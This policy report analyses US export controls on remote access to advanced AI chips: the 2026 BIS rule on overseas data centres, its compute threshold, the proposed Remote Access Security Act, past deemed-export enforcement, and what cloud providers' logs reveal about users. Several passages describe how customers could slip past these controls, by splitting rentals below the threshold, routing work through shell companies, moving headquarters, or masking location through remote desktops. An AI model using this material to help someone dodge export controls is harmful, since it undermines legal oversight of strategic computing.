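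Under this design, BIS's older opinions, which treat supplying computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, can still apply in some cases. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule materially narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it.

Suppose an American supplier sells 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre in Osaka, which plans to rent half of them to a company in Shenzhen. The supplier apparently needs a licence for the whole shipment, because the rule concerns the data centre where the chips will be used, not just the chips rented to the Shenzhen company. It would not need one under this section if all the tenants were Japanese companies renting the chips for their own use, even if every engineer who logged in were a Chinese citizen.

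"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in the listed places. This inquiry goes further than the headquarters test. A person in the EAR can be an individual, so the Osaka operator may have to ask about a customer's shareholder who lives in Beijing. But he is not a parent company, and his stake alone would not trigger the licence requirement. Neither the inquiry nor the test covers the customer's staff, unless they own or control the company.

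The EAR also control transfers within a foreign country, which include a change in an item's use or user. If the Osaka data centre starts renting enough of its chips to the Shenzhen company, even years after they arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. This is the closest the rule comes to regulating the rental itself, since no chip moves. It also gives operators a reason to keep checking their customers, because a Chinese company could buy a Japanese tenant.

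Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule either. The EAR's *de minimis* allowance normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on it when they know of a prohibited use.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips but does not clearly make the existing rental illegal. BIS may have chosen this sanction because an unchanged rental involves neither a shipment nor a new use. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The provision addresses arrangements like Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba.

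BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, because it considers them less dangerous. The exemption depends on what the chips are used for rather than who uses them. ByteDance could rent a cluster to run TikTok's video feed without bringing the data centre under the licence requirement, but the exemption would not cover training a language model on the same chips. The operator could identify ByteDance and every engineer involved without knowing which of the two was under way.

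A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not lift section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must still consider whether its tenants are Chinese.

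### Working the threshold

BIS counts computing power as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The TPP is the same for 8-bit operations because the chip performs twice as many per second. It therefore takes about 760 of these chips to reach the threshold.

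A little over 300 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would reach the threshold, since each equals roughly two and a half H100s. The reported Chinese rentals far exceed it. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 are more than 40 times, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 are more than 100 times. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s would cost about $1.1 million for 30 days. The $28,000 that Shenzhen University spent on its AWS account would rent them for about 18 hours.

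The threshold therefore exempts most academic experiments and small start-ups. It also makes the rule a poor tool against small military projects, which may need far less computing power than a leading language model. BIS appears to have accepted this, since it describes the rule's aim as keeping the companies from training advanced models.

TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer uses them. A customer with 700 H100s for a year could do far more computation than a customer with 800 for an afternoon, but only the second would exceed the threshold. Customers could also stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would not work well for one large training run, but it would suit a company running many smaller experiments or answering its users' questions with a finished model.

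The rule limits this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data. Two buildings that one operator runs as a single system would count together, but data centers run by two competing providers presumably would not, even if the same Chinese company rented from both.

How to count several Chinese customers in one data centre is less clear. BIS writes of power supplied to "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately. Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators to consider keeping compute for customers from the listed places separate from their other compute, which suggests a combined total. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in Osaka, the operator needs a licence only if their compute is counted together. The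 firm names the threshold and how to aggregate compute as key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

### Chips that stay in the United States

BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in the rule's summary but to data centres "wherever located" in the background section. Section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. For a physical item, an export means sending it out of the United States, a reexport means sending it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a single foreign country. The section therefore doesn't cover a GPU shipped from Texas to Virginia, and Stan's report that suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, is too broad for chips that never leave the United States.

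The purpose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced supports the narrower reading. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the problem as companies getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. The release also attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which may help explain the rule's uneven wording.

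ByteDance could therefore rent a thousand H100s in Virginia under its own name without anyone needing a licence under this section, while the same rental in Osaka would require one. This large exception for American sites may draw some Chinese demand to the United States. The rule might still affect a provider that runs its Virginia and Osaka sites as one system. If the sites count as linked data centres, Chinese use in Virginia might count towards the total that decides whether new chips for Osaka need a licence.

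The location of the chips also matters when a domestic account is run for a foreign firm. The section does not apply if an American company uses chips in Virginia to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. If the company uses enough chips in Osaka instead, the words "to or for" cover the arrangement even though the provider's customer is American, provided that the exporter or operator has the required knowledge. The rule is therefore one of the few that reach the beneficiary of the work.

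### Where the headquarters test came from

The test predates the concern with rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built it into the October 2023 chip controls, which it issued to strengthen the previous year's restrictions. A control based only on destination would have let a Chinese company take delivery through a subsidiary in another country. BIS restated the test in its May 2026 enforcement guidance, and in the November rule it calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing one.

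Checking the company is easier than checking each user's nationality. A company has one headquarters and usually one ultimate parent, so an operator can look them up before signing a contract and does not have to repeat the search whenever an engineer joins or leaves. Checking the company also fits the risk reasonably well, because a model that ByteDance's staff train in Singapore belongs to ByteDance whatever passports they hold.

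The test is hard to apply to owners who are not companies. If one man in Shenzhen owns an American start-up outright, the start-up has no parent company in China and may fall outside the section, although the operator's inquiry into ownership should find him. He might also be receiving the work himself, but the rule refers to an "entity" with a headquarters, which a person does not have. A developer in Beijing who rented 800 H100s in his own name would probably be outside the rule unless the work was for a company, though few individuals could afford to rent that many.

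A company founded in Beijing could also leave the scope of the test by moving its headquarters to Singapore, even if it kept the same founders, engineers and investors. BIS asks operators to look for indirect control, which could expose a move made only on paper. A real move is harder to object to, because the test concerns where a company is run.

### The terms for selling chips to China

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on selling chips to China but required information about remote users. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. Under the new rule, reproduced on GovInfo, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. If the exporter does not meet them, the presumption of refusal still applies.

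One condition is that the exporter give BIS a list of any intended remote end users of IaaS who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. The exporter has to get the names from the buyer or another party that knows them, so in practice the duty to identify remote users falls on the buyer.

The wording could include individuals. It covers users "located in" the eight places as well as entities with headquarters there, so a freelance developer in Shanghai could count as a remote end user. A Chinese citizen working for a Canadian company in Toronto would not. It is still unclear whether an engineer at a listed company needs her own entry, but BIS is very unlikely to have expected a full staff list, because it estimated that the new policy would bring 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3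 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

A literal list of intended users would be strange. If a Chinese cloud company buys the chips, most of those users are probably in China, so the exporter would have to submit much of the buyer's future customer list before the chips arrived. New customers would soon make the list out of date.

The buyer must also have KYC procedures to keep out prohibited users, including military and military-intelligence users. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify further commitments. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer and its IaaS customers must not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the licence application. They also must not give prohibited parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions cover the finished model as well as the use of the chips,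 which a check at sign-up does not do. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but enforcing promises about files inside a Chinese data centre will be difficult.

The January and November policies do not fit together well. BIS reviews an H200 export to a buyer in China case by case if the exporter meets the conditions, but it still presumes refusal if the same chip is for a Chinese company's own data centre in another country. If a Japanese data centre buys the chip and rents it to that Chinese company, review is again case by case under the November rule. The Chinese company could get the same computing power in all three arrangements. Treating rental more leniently makes some sense, because a foreign operator can end the service, but it is hard to explain on security grounds why a Chinese company is treated more strictly abroad than at home.

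### The House and Senate bills

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce authority over remote access alongside its existing authority over exports. No one would need a licence under the act until Commerce wrote rules requiring one, and those rules could be narrower than the act allows.

The House text covers any "foreign person" who accesses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. It could therefore support a licence requirement for a single employee, even one working in the United States. For example, it would cover a British engineer in Seattle who logs in to a controlled chip in Virginia. If she ran the same job from a terminal inside the Virginia data centre, her access would no longer be remote.

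The House text could also extend beyond rented chips, because software can be a controlled item. Commerce might use that text to restrict access to a program or model that a company hosts on its own servers. It claimed this power in June without a clear legal basis. The Senate text covers only infrastructure services. Customers of Anthropic's Fable did not rent the processors it ran on, so the Senate text would probably not cover access to that model.

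The Senate text also replaces "foreign person" with "foreign person of concern". This would exclude most of the allied nationals whom the House text covers, such as the Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech. The Senate text could still cover individuals. Whether a Chinese engineer in Seattle counts as "of concern" depends on how her citizenship, location and employer are weighed. A test based on the employer alone would bring the bill close to the November rule.

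Neither version is law, and the Senate does not appear to have passed either one. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The four cases

The table applies the November rule and the two bills to the four invented cases. It assumes that the work uses more than 760 H100s, that the exception for recommender systems does not apply, and that the exporter or operator has the knowledge the rule requires. Neither bill would immediately require a licence, so the last two columns show what Commerce could regulate if the bills passed.

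| Case | November 2026 rule | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chinese engineer at a US company | Not covered, because the company is American | Covered if she logs in from outside the data centre | Covered only if she counts as "of concern" |
| B. Chinese contractor in Shanghai | Not covered if he works alone for the US company; possibly covered if a Chinese agency employs him and the chips are abroad | Covered | Covered only if he or his agency counts as "of concern" |
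| C. Professor's collaborator abroad | Covered only if the chips are abroad and the work is also for an institution based in a listed country | Covered, whatever country he is in | Covered only if he or his institution counts as "of concern" |
| D. US shell company for a foreign firm | Covered if the chips are abroad and the firm is based in a listed country; otherwise not | Covered if the foreign firm's own people log in; doubtful if Americans do | As in the House text, but only if the firm or its people count as "of concern" |

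In case B, how the controls apply can depend on who employs the contractor. If he is a freelancer, the computing power goes to an American company and benefits that company. If a Shanghai agency employs him to do the same work, a Chinese entity is arguably getting indirect access, even though the finished model goes to its American client. BIS could clear this up by saying whether "to" an entity covers a contractor that uses compute only on its client's behalf.

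Under the House text, the contractor's own status matters more. An American citizen who took over his job in Shanghai would not be a foreign person, so the bill would not let Commerce control that citizen's access, even from China. It would let Commerce control the access of the engineer in case A, even though she lives in Seattle.

In case C, the rule would treat two co-authors differently because of their institutions. A joint project with a university in Beijing could be work "for" a Chinese entity, since BIS's text is not limited to businesses. A joint project with a university in Toronto would not be, even if the Toronto collaborator were a Chinese citizen and the Beijing collaborator a Canadian. However, few academic projects use 760 H100s, and an American university's own cluster is normally in the United States, which puts it outside the rule.

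The November rule and the House text differ most on the shell company in case D. Suppose the shell hires American citizens in Ohio to train a model on chips in Osaka and then sends the model to its Chinese owner. The November rule covers this both because the shell has a Chinese parent and because the work is for a Chinese company. If an American friend holds the shares instead, the words "or for" still cover it. The House text is about access by a foreign person, and no foreign person logs in here. Commerce would have to argue that the Chinese company reaches the chips through its American staff, which stretches the ordinary meaning of access.

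The shell can avoid the rule by renting in Virginia instead. Even if it rents in Osaka, somebody has to discover the Chinese company before the rule can affect the shell. The data centre's operator will see American users, an American account holder and perhaps an American shareholder, and the rule requires nothing of an operator that has looked properly and found no sign of anyone else.

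## How well have deemed-export duties worked inside companies and universities?

The November rule on rented chips focuses on companies, but the deemed-export rule has long required American employers to consider the nationality of individual employees. Employers can usually do this because they know whom they have hired, but it is harder to establish whether they do. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported low compliance in 1999 and 2000, and later audits mostly found that Commerce was not checking compliance.

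### What the employer has to do

The duty falls on the organisation that employs or hosts the foreign national, not on the technology's supplier. If an American manufacturer shares a controlled sensor design with a company in Boston, the manufacturer does not normally have to ask which engineers will read it. The company must classify the design and check whether each engineer's nationality means a licence is required. If it is, the company must keep the design from that engineer until BIS approves.

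The application describes the person as well as the technology. The employer sends BIS the engineer's CV, visa type and list of publications, according to *Export Controls* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that at the time the Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed every application, and the FBI searched its records for the person's name. The CIA had stopped taking part in October 2001 because its searches turned up so little.

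Almost all of the licences came with security conditions. One example in the inspector general's report required the employer to monitor the use of computers above a set power, to make sure that people used them only for their jobs. This comes closer to a duty on the users of compute than the deemed-export rule does, because it concerns what people run on a powerful machine rather than what they learn about it. It would also cover the contractor who quietly starts running jobs for a second client.

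Employers carry out such conditions through a technology control plan, a document that sets out which technology is controlled, who may see it, and how locks, passwords and supervision keep it from everyone else. Many licences require the employer to write such procedures and send BIS a copy.

American employers also have to address deemed exports when they sponsor a foreign worker for a temporary work visa, such as the H-1B that many engineers and programmers hold. In 2010 the immigration service added a section on deemed exports to Form I-129, the petition employers file for these visas. The employer certifies that it has reviewed the export rules and either needs no licence to share its technology with the worker or will withhold the technology until it has one.

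The form makes the employer consider, before the worker starts, whether it needs a licence, and Commerce told GAO that a false answer could support a charge of making a false statement. But the immigration service could not track the answers electronically, so nobody could easily check whether employers who said they needed a licence had applied for one. The form also does not cover people who do not need an employer's petition, such as most foreign students and anyone working from abroad.

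### How many people get licences

Deemed-export licences have never been numerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 1,026 cases in the 2001 fiscal year and 1,016 in 2002, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*, although the inspector general's figures for 2002 add up to only 706. In 2003 there were about 846 deemed-export applications, 7 percent of all export licence applications. BIS approved 777 (92 percent), rejected nine and returned the other 60 without a decision. Four companies filed more than 60 percent of the applications, and most of the technology was in computing, telecommunications and electronics.

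About 85 percent of the 2003 applications concerned people from 12 countries that the inspector general considered worrying, including China, India, Iran and Russia. From October 1999 to June 2003, BIS approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranians and Iraqis, although it generally refused exports to both countries. A BIS lawyer had reasoned in 1997 that a ban on exports to Iran did not cover sharing information with an Iranian in the United States. The inspector general objected that the whole point of the deemed-export rule was to treat such sharing as an export to the person's home country.

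GAO tried to work out how many people should have had licences. From 2004 to 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas in engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences for people from 13 countries of concern. In the same period, Commerce licensed the release of technology to 3,178 people from those countries, or about three for every thousand visas.

The share of visa holders covered by licences varied greatly by country. GAO did not name the countries, but one, presumably India, had about 818,000 of the visas and 444 people covered. Another, presumably China, had 149,000 visas and 2,184 people covered. A visa holder from the second country was therefore about 27 times as likely to be covered.

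This comparison cannot show how many employers broke the law, because many visa holders never see controlled technology. Commerce also pointed out that a licence exception covered some releases to nationals of three of the countries. It argued that the proportion was about right because 0.3 percent of ordinary exports needed a licence too. GAO was not persuaded, and the argument is weak, since the share of goods shipments that need a licence does not show what engineers read at work. A better test would have been to sample visa holders and find out what technology they used. GAO recommended this, and Commerce agreed.

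The newest annual figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cover all export licences together, although it has published separate statistics on deemed exports for 2018 to 2022. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS processed 37,943 applications and approved 85 percent, taking 38 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when BIS handled about 30,500 applications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

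These averages are within the legal limit. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that BIS has nine days for its first review, other agencies then have 30 days to advise, and BIS must settle the application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The clock can stop while the applicant answers questions. Delays have also been worse at times than the averages suggest. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that officials suspended all licence processing for months, starting early in 2025. Even two months is a long wait for an engineer whose job depends on a controlled file.

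### The 2004 inspection and the changes BIS withdrew

For the 2004 report, the inspector general's staff interviewed officials and visited nine universities, including MIT and Stanford. They also spoke to three large technology companies and two defence contractors about their procedures. They selected 111 licences for closer study but could not fully assess them, because a fault in BIS's system kept the bureau from producing the CVs and background-check results.

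The inspector general concluded that the rules let too many people access controlled technology without a licence, and recommended two changes. One was to make employers apply for a licence if the technology was controlled for the country where a person was born, whatever their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. This would have closed an obvious gap, but it would also have covered people who left a country as infants and had no remaining connection to it.

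The other change concerned the word "and" in the regulations' definition of "use", which lists an item's operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. BIS's senior licensing officials read this to mean that a foreign national received controlled "use" technology only if the information covered all six activities. The inspector general thought any one should be enough, since hardly anybody does all six on the same machine. Under the inspector general's reading, teaching a Chinese student to operate a controlled instrument could have required a licence.

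Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first agreed that the word should be read as "and/or". But university associations told the government in July 2004 that the recommendations caused them "grave concern", according to COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004). When BIS asked for public comments in 2005, companies and universities raised many objections. BIS withdrew the proposal in May 2006 without changing any rule. In answering questions about the decision, the bureau confirmed that it would still look at the most recent citizenship or residency and that all six activities had to be present.

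BIS told GAO that its definition was meant to let foreign researchers run controlled equipment while preventing them from reverse-engineering it. That aim is coherent, but it makes the rule a poor model for compute, because someone who rents a GPU only operates it, and BIS chose not to restrict operation alone.

Commerce then had a Deemed Export Advisory Committee review the policy. According to GAO's summary, the committee's 2007 report found that the controls could significantly strengthen national security by keeping civilian technology from foreign militaries and terrorists. It also found that they could harm American industry and universities by imposing costs that overseas competitors did not face. It reported that 65 percent of American manufacturers were short of qualified staff, particularly scientists and engineers, and that foreign nationals on H-1B visas could fill many of the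 posts.

### Universities

Most campus research is excluded from the duty because researchers intend to publish it. The inspector general found that university staff could not clearly separate basic and applied research, which the exclusion covers, from product development, which it does not. Staff instead asked whether anyone had restricted publication. That test is easy to apply, but a researcher can intend to publish, share her work with a foreign student for two years and then decide to keep it secret.

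Teaching is exempt as well. A university can offer a course on designing high-performance machine tools to students of any nationality, provided the course is in its catalogue. A company that taught the same material as a proprietary course would need a licence to teach students of some nationalities.

A sponsor can bring research back under the rules by restricting what the researchers may publish. BIS's guidance said that a government sponsor's right to clear papers in advance did not have this effect, but BIS officials agreed with the inspector general that the guidance was wrong. If BIS can make this mistake, a professor reading a grant contract may well make it too.

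One small defence contractor misjudged its contracts and let a South African national work on two military projects without seeking an export licence. One project involved magnetic sensors and the other special metal alloys. The first contract restricted publication but did not mention export controls, and the second cited only the law on military exports. The contractor assumed that the customer would have told it if civilian controls applied. Defense Department specialists later determined that both technologies required a licence for South Africa.

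Equipment is the other way university research can come back under deemed-export rules. Fermenters of 20 litres or more are on the control list because they can grow agents for biological weapons. Two of the nine universities had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres that almost any student or researcher could use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 answers, a foreign student may work beside such a machine without a licence. She may also read manuals that the maker supplies freely to buyers, because they count as published. The laboratory has to consider a licence if it gives her unpublished technical information that meets the definition of "use" or concerns how to develop or produce the machine.

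Even a large federal research agency could not tell whether it needed licences. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had long considered its work exempt, but after a BIS presentation in 2007 it began to worry about foreign scientists in its new high-security laboratories. GAO reports that BIS advised it to apply, so from August 2008 it filed 37 applications. BIS approved 28, returned nine and asked NIH to explain why foreign scientists had been working there without licences. In December 2009, a BIS official told NIH orally that it did not need any more licences, although the definition had not changed in the meantime.

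BIS has since paid universities more attention. By the end of fiscal year 2023, it had assigned a special agent to each of 29 institutions whose research it considered especially sensitive. A year earlier, however, GAO had found that BIS had not fully assessed which universities were at risk of releasing technology improperly, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023).

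### Penalties

Between 2004 and 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing technology to foreign nationals without a licence. The largest fine was $560,000, for giving technical data to a national of a country that GAO did not name. In criminal cases involving nationals of the same country, the penalties included $517,000 in fines, and one company and two individuals lost their export privileges for 20 years. For comparison, BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for all export violations in 2025.

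To convict someone of a crime, prosecutors must prove that they broke the rules wilfully. Officials told GAO that this was difficult, which may help explain the low number of cases. A release of technology also leaves less evidence than a shipment, which passes through customs with paperwork. For example, two engineers can discuss a drawing without leaving any record.

Burns (2013), in *Cloudy, with a Chance of Fines*, describes a case that arose from joint research and involved an atmospheric sensor and Pakistan's space agency, SUPARCO. The University of Massachusetts at Lowell agreed to a $100,000 fine, which BIS suspended. The sensor was not on the control list, but SUPARCO was on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally need a licence to receive American goods. This seems to have been an ordinary export, not a deemed one. Although the collaboration had led to a published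 article on the upper atmosphere, the exemption for open research did not cover the equipment. For the professor in case C, her collaborator's employer may matter more than his nationality.

### Who checks the employers

Commerce has mostly relied on employers to apply the rule correctly, and has seldom looked for those that did not. In 2001 it screened about 54,000 visa applications for possible unlicensed releases and referred about 160 to its field offices. In 2009 it screened 150 and referred one. Officials told GAO that pursuing specific leads produced better investigations, but had no documents to show this.

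Commerce also did not check whether employers with licences met their security conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) recommended that it monitor these conditions. The inspector general repeated the recommendation in 2004, warning that a company could keep receiving licences whether or not it had complied with the last one. BIS set up a monitoring programme in 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities, but many licences still stated that BIS would monitor employers. Defense Department officials said they were willing to approve many applications only because of the security conditions, but nobody was checking that employers met them.

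Small companies were the most likely to overlook the duty. Officials and most of the 33 organisations that GAO met said many small and medium-sized firms, especially in biotechnology, did not know about it. BIS planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008 but reached only 11 percent of them.

The most recent audit suggests that outside checks are still weak. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) examined a random sample of 76 licences that BIS had approved for exports to China and found that officials had followed the rules in every case. But the audit could only test applications that companies had submitted, and since 2022 employers have not needed a deemed-export licence for most advanced-chip technology.

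BIS still had no programme for assessing companies' internal controls, a weakness the inspector general had pointed out in 2023. This time BIS agreed to take steps to reduce the risk and planned more meetings with the companies concerned. Meetings might help a firm that does not understand the rules, but they do not show whether a Chinese engineer's login gives access to restricted files.

BIS would need more staff to inspect employers regularly. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, but much of the recent funding went to controls on Russia and to a new office for technology supply chains.

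### Applying this to rented compute

The main strength of the deemed-export model is that it puts the duty on the party that knows the people involved. The employer in case A could state its engineer's immigration status in minutes, while a cloud provider would have to collect the documents from a stranger. The advantage is smaller for the contractor in case B, and smaller still in case C, where the professor may know her collaborator well but the university has no file on him.

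Classifying rented compute would be easier than classifying technology has been if the duty depended on the chips, because a provider could tell its customer that a cluster exceeds a certain computing power. NIH and the defence contractor went wrong because they had to decide what kind of information they held. If the duty depended on the purpose of the work, customers would likewise have to judge their own projects, and firms that had never dealt with export controls would probably misjudge them.

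Requiring a licence for each person would not work on a large scale. In 2009, the United States approved 142,758 high-technology H-1B visas for people from GAO's 13 countries, and Commerce licensed releases to 568 people from those countries. If only 1 percent of those visa holders had needed a licence to use rented chips, the number of people to review would have more than tripled. If they had each needed a separate application, BIS would have had nearly five times as many applications as it handled for all exports in 2025. A general permission for the employer, with records that BIS could inspect, would avoid most of this work.

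However, the inspections would have to be real. BIS relies on employers wanting to protect their own technology, but Commerce's enforcement officials told GAO that many small and medium-sized employers had no means of protecting it. This motive is also a weaker safeguard for rented compute, and the shell company in case D does not have it. Under a duty copied from the deemed-export rule, that company would write its own control plan, certify its own users and keep its own records.

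## What can a cloud provider see of the people behind an account?

A cloud provider's own records could help test what an account holder claims about its users. They show in detail what each login did, but they usually identify the person only by a label that the account holder chose. Matching the label to a name normally requires the account holder's staff directory, and finding out the person's nationality requires its personnel files.

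### From login to log entry

Suppose the engineer at the drug company wants to train a model on AWS, and her employer manages staff logins through its own identity system. She logs in there, probably with a password and a code from her phone. The identity system then sends AWS a signed message confirming her login and specifying which role she may use. A role is a set of permissions, such as being allowed to start training jobs, and many employees can share one.

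According to *assume-role-with-saml*, AWS's manual page for this kind of sign-in, AWS validates the message with keys the company has already uploaded from its identity system. This confirms that the message came from that system, but not that the system correctly identified the person at the keyboard. The engineer needs no AWS password. She receives temporary credentials, which last an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the company allows it.

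When she starts the job, AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records the request. The entry might show that at 14:05 on 3 March, someone at a network address in Boston requested a training job using the role "ModelTraining" in account 123456789012, in a session named "u48213". AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists everything the identity part of an entry can contain, including the type of credential, the role, the session name and the account number. It lists no field for a date of birth or nationality.

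The company chooses the session's name and could have used the engineer's. Her sign-in creates another entry, which includes the identifier that the company's system uses for her. AWS recommends an identifier that is not associated with personal information, which protects her privacy but can leave AWS with a code that means nothing outside the company.

The company can trace the code back to a user. In an example from AWS, an administrator wants to know who shut down a machine. She finds the shutdown in the log, notes the role session, and searches for the sign-in that opened it, which identifies the user. The drug company could trace a training job in the same way and then look up the identifier in its staff directory. AWS could presumably trace the job as far as the identifier.

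Some companies manage their staff's access through an AWS directory service, IAM Identity Center. AWS's *CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center* explains that the service's log entries identify each user by a long string of letters and digits, which administrators look up in the directory. The identity part of these entries no longer includes a username after changes that AWS scheduled for July 2025, although a sign-in entry may still include one elsewhere. AWS may therefore store the engineer's name in the directory, but her employer supplied it and AWS has not checked it against an identity document.

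A company that wants more reliable records can require a "source identity" for each session. This is a label of 2 to 64 characters that the user cannot change during the session, and it stays attached if she switches roles. AWS does not control what the label contains. An example in AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* sets it to "Admin", which could refer to anyone in an IT department.

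Training jobs often run longer than a login session. Identity Center can let a job continue with the engineer's permissions after she signs out, and the log then links her session to the job. SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, has a feature that adds the specific user to log entries that would otherwise show only a role, according to AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026). With the right settings, a company can tie each training job to one user ID. A provider could require those settings for customers who rent large amounts of compute.

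Even then, the log has gaps. Customers can search 90 days of history by default and have to arrange longer storage themselves, so by September the drug company may have lost its record of a job from March. The default history records administrative actions, such as starting a training job, but according to AWS it doesn't record when stored files are read or written. If the engineer later downloaded the finished model from storage, that would not appear unless the company had paid for extra logging.

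### Where the individual disappears

Many companies have software that starts a training job whenever engineers change the code. The log then shows the software's role, and only the company's own records show whose change started the job. If several SageMaker machines share a role, AWS notes that by default a log entry does not identify which one was used. The source identity label also disappears from the log when an AWS service carries out an action on the user's behalf. After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Greenberg Traurig warned companies of a similar problem, that foreign employees might be using AI models through internal tools and automated agents without logging in to the models themselves.

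University clusters usually have a scheduler, a program that queues researchers' jobs and assigns them to free machines. A university that rents extra machines at busy times can let the scheduler start them all with one credential. The provider sees requests from the scheduler, and the university keeps the record of which username submitted each job.

People also work through remote desktops, which let them control a computer in another place. Companies use these for ordinary reasons, such as keeping confidential files off laptops. If the contractor in case B works from Shanghai through his client's remote desktop in Chicago, the cloud provider records the Chicago address. Similarly, if a company network sends all its traffic through one office, the provider records that office's address.

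Other companies can stand between the provider and the user. If a customer lets an outside software vendor work in its AWS account, the log records the vendor's account number but not the name of the vendor's employee. When capacity is resold, the provider knows the reseller and the reseller knows its customer, but perhaps only that customer knows who is running the job.

A tenant that leases a whole cluster may receive little more than bare machines and install its own login system and scheduler. The provider watches for hardware faults and can measure power and network traffic, but the tenant's engineers may not need accounts with the provider. Such leases suit the largest training runs, so providers may know least about individual users where the computing power is greatest. They should know the tenant much better, from negotiating the lease.

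### Name, nationality, location and employer

A provider that wanted to know more about a user would need different evidence for each fact.

| Fact | Evidence that would establish it | What the provider normally has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A government photo ID matched to a live face | A label chosen by the account holder | Someone else may use the login later |
| Nationality | A passport, with proof of any permanent residency elsewhere | Nothing | One document may not show a person's full status |
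| Location | A network address that agrees with other signs, such as the device's own location | A network address | Remote desktops and private networks hide the real place |
| Employer | Confirmation from the employer | A sign-in approved by the account holder's system | Contractors and guests have logins too |

Nationality is the hardest of these to establish from a document, because export law counts permanent residency as well as citizenship. A driving licence normally shows neither, and a passport shows only citizenship.

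The employer in case A has better but incomplete evidence. New employees in the United States complete Form I-9, on which they state whether they are citizens, permanent residents or other noncitizens with permission to work. These categories are close to the legal test for a foreign person, but the last one includes both protected refugees, who are not foreign persons, and engineers on work visas, who are. The form also may not give a country of citizenship. The employer would have to ask a few more questions, and it probably has no Form I-9 for the contractor in Shanghai.

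Location is the easiest fact for a provider to collect, because every request includes a network address, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies preparing for controls on remote access consider audit logs and screening by location and network address. Such screening would catch a careless user in a sanctioned country, but would miss a user there who works through a remote desktop in another country.

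A sign-in through the drug company's identity system is fairly good evidence that the company has accepted the user. It is weaker evidence that she works there, and it is no evidence of whether she also works for someone else.

### Identity proofing

Identity proofing means establishing that a person is who they claim to be. The main American standard for it is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. NIST wrote it for federal agencies' online services, so it does not bind commercial cloud companies, but private identity-checking firms often measure themselves against it.

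The service first collects enough details to single out one person. It then checks that the applicant's documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the applicant is the person the documents describe, for example by comparing a selfie with a passport photo.

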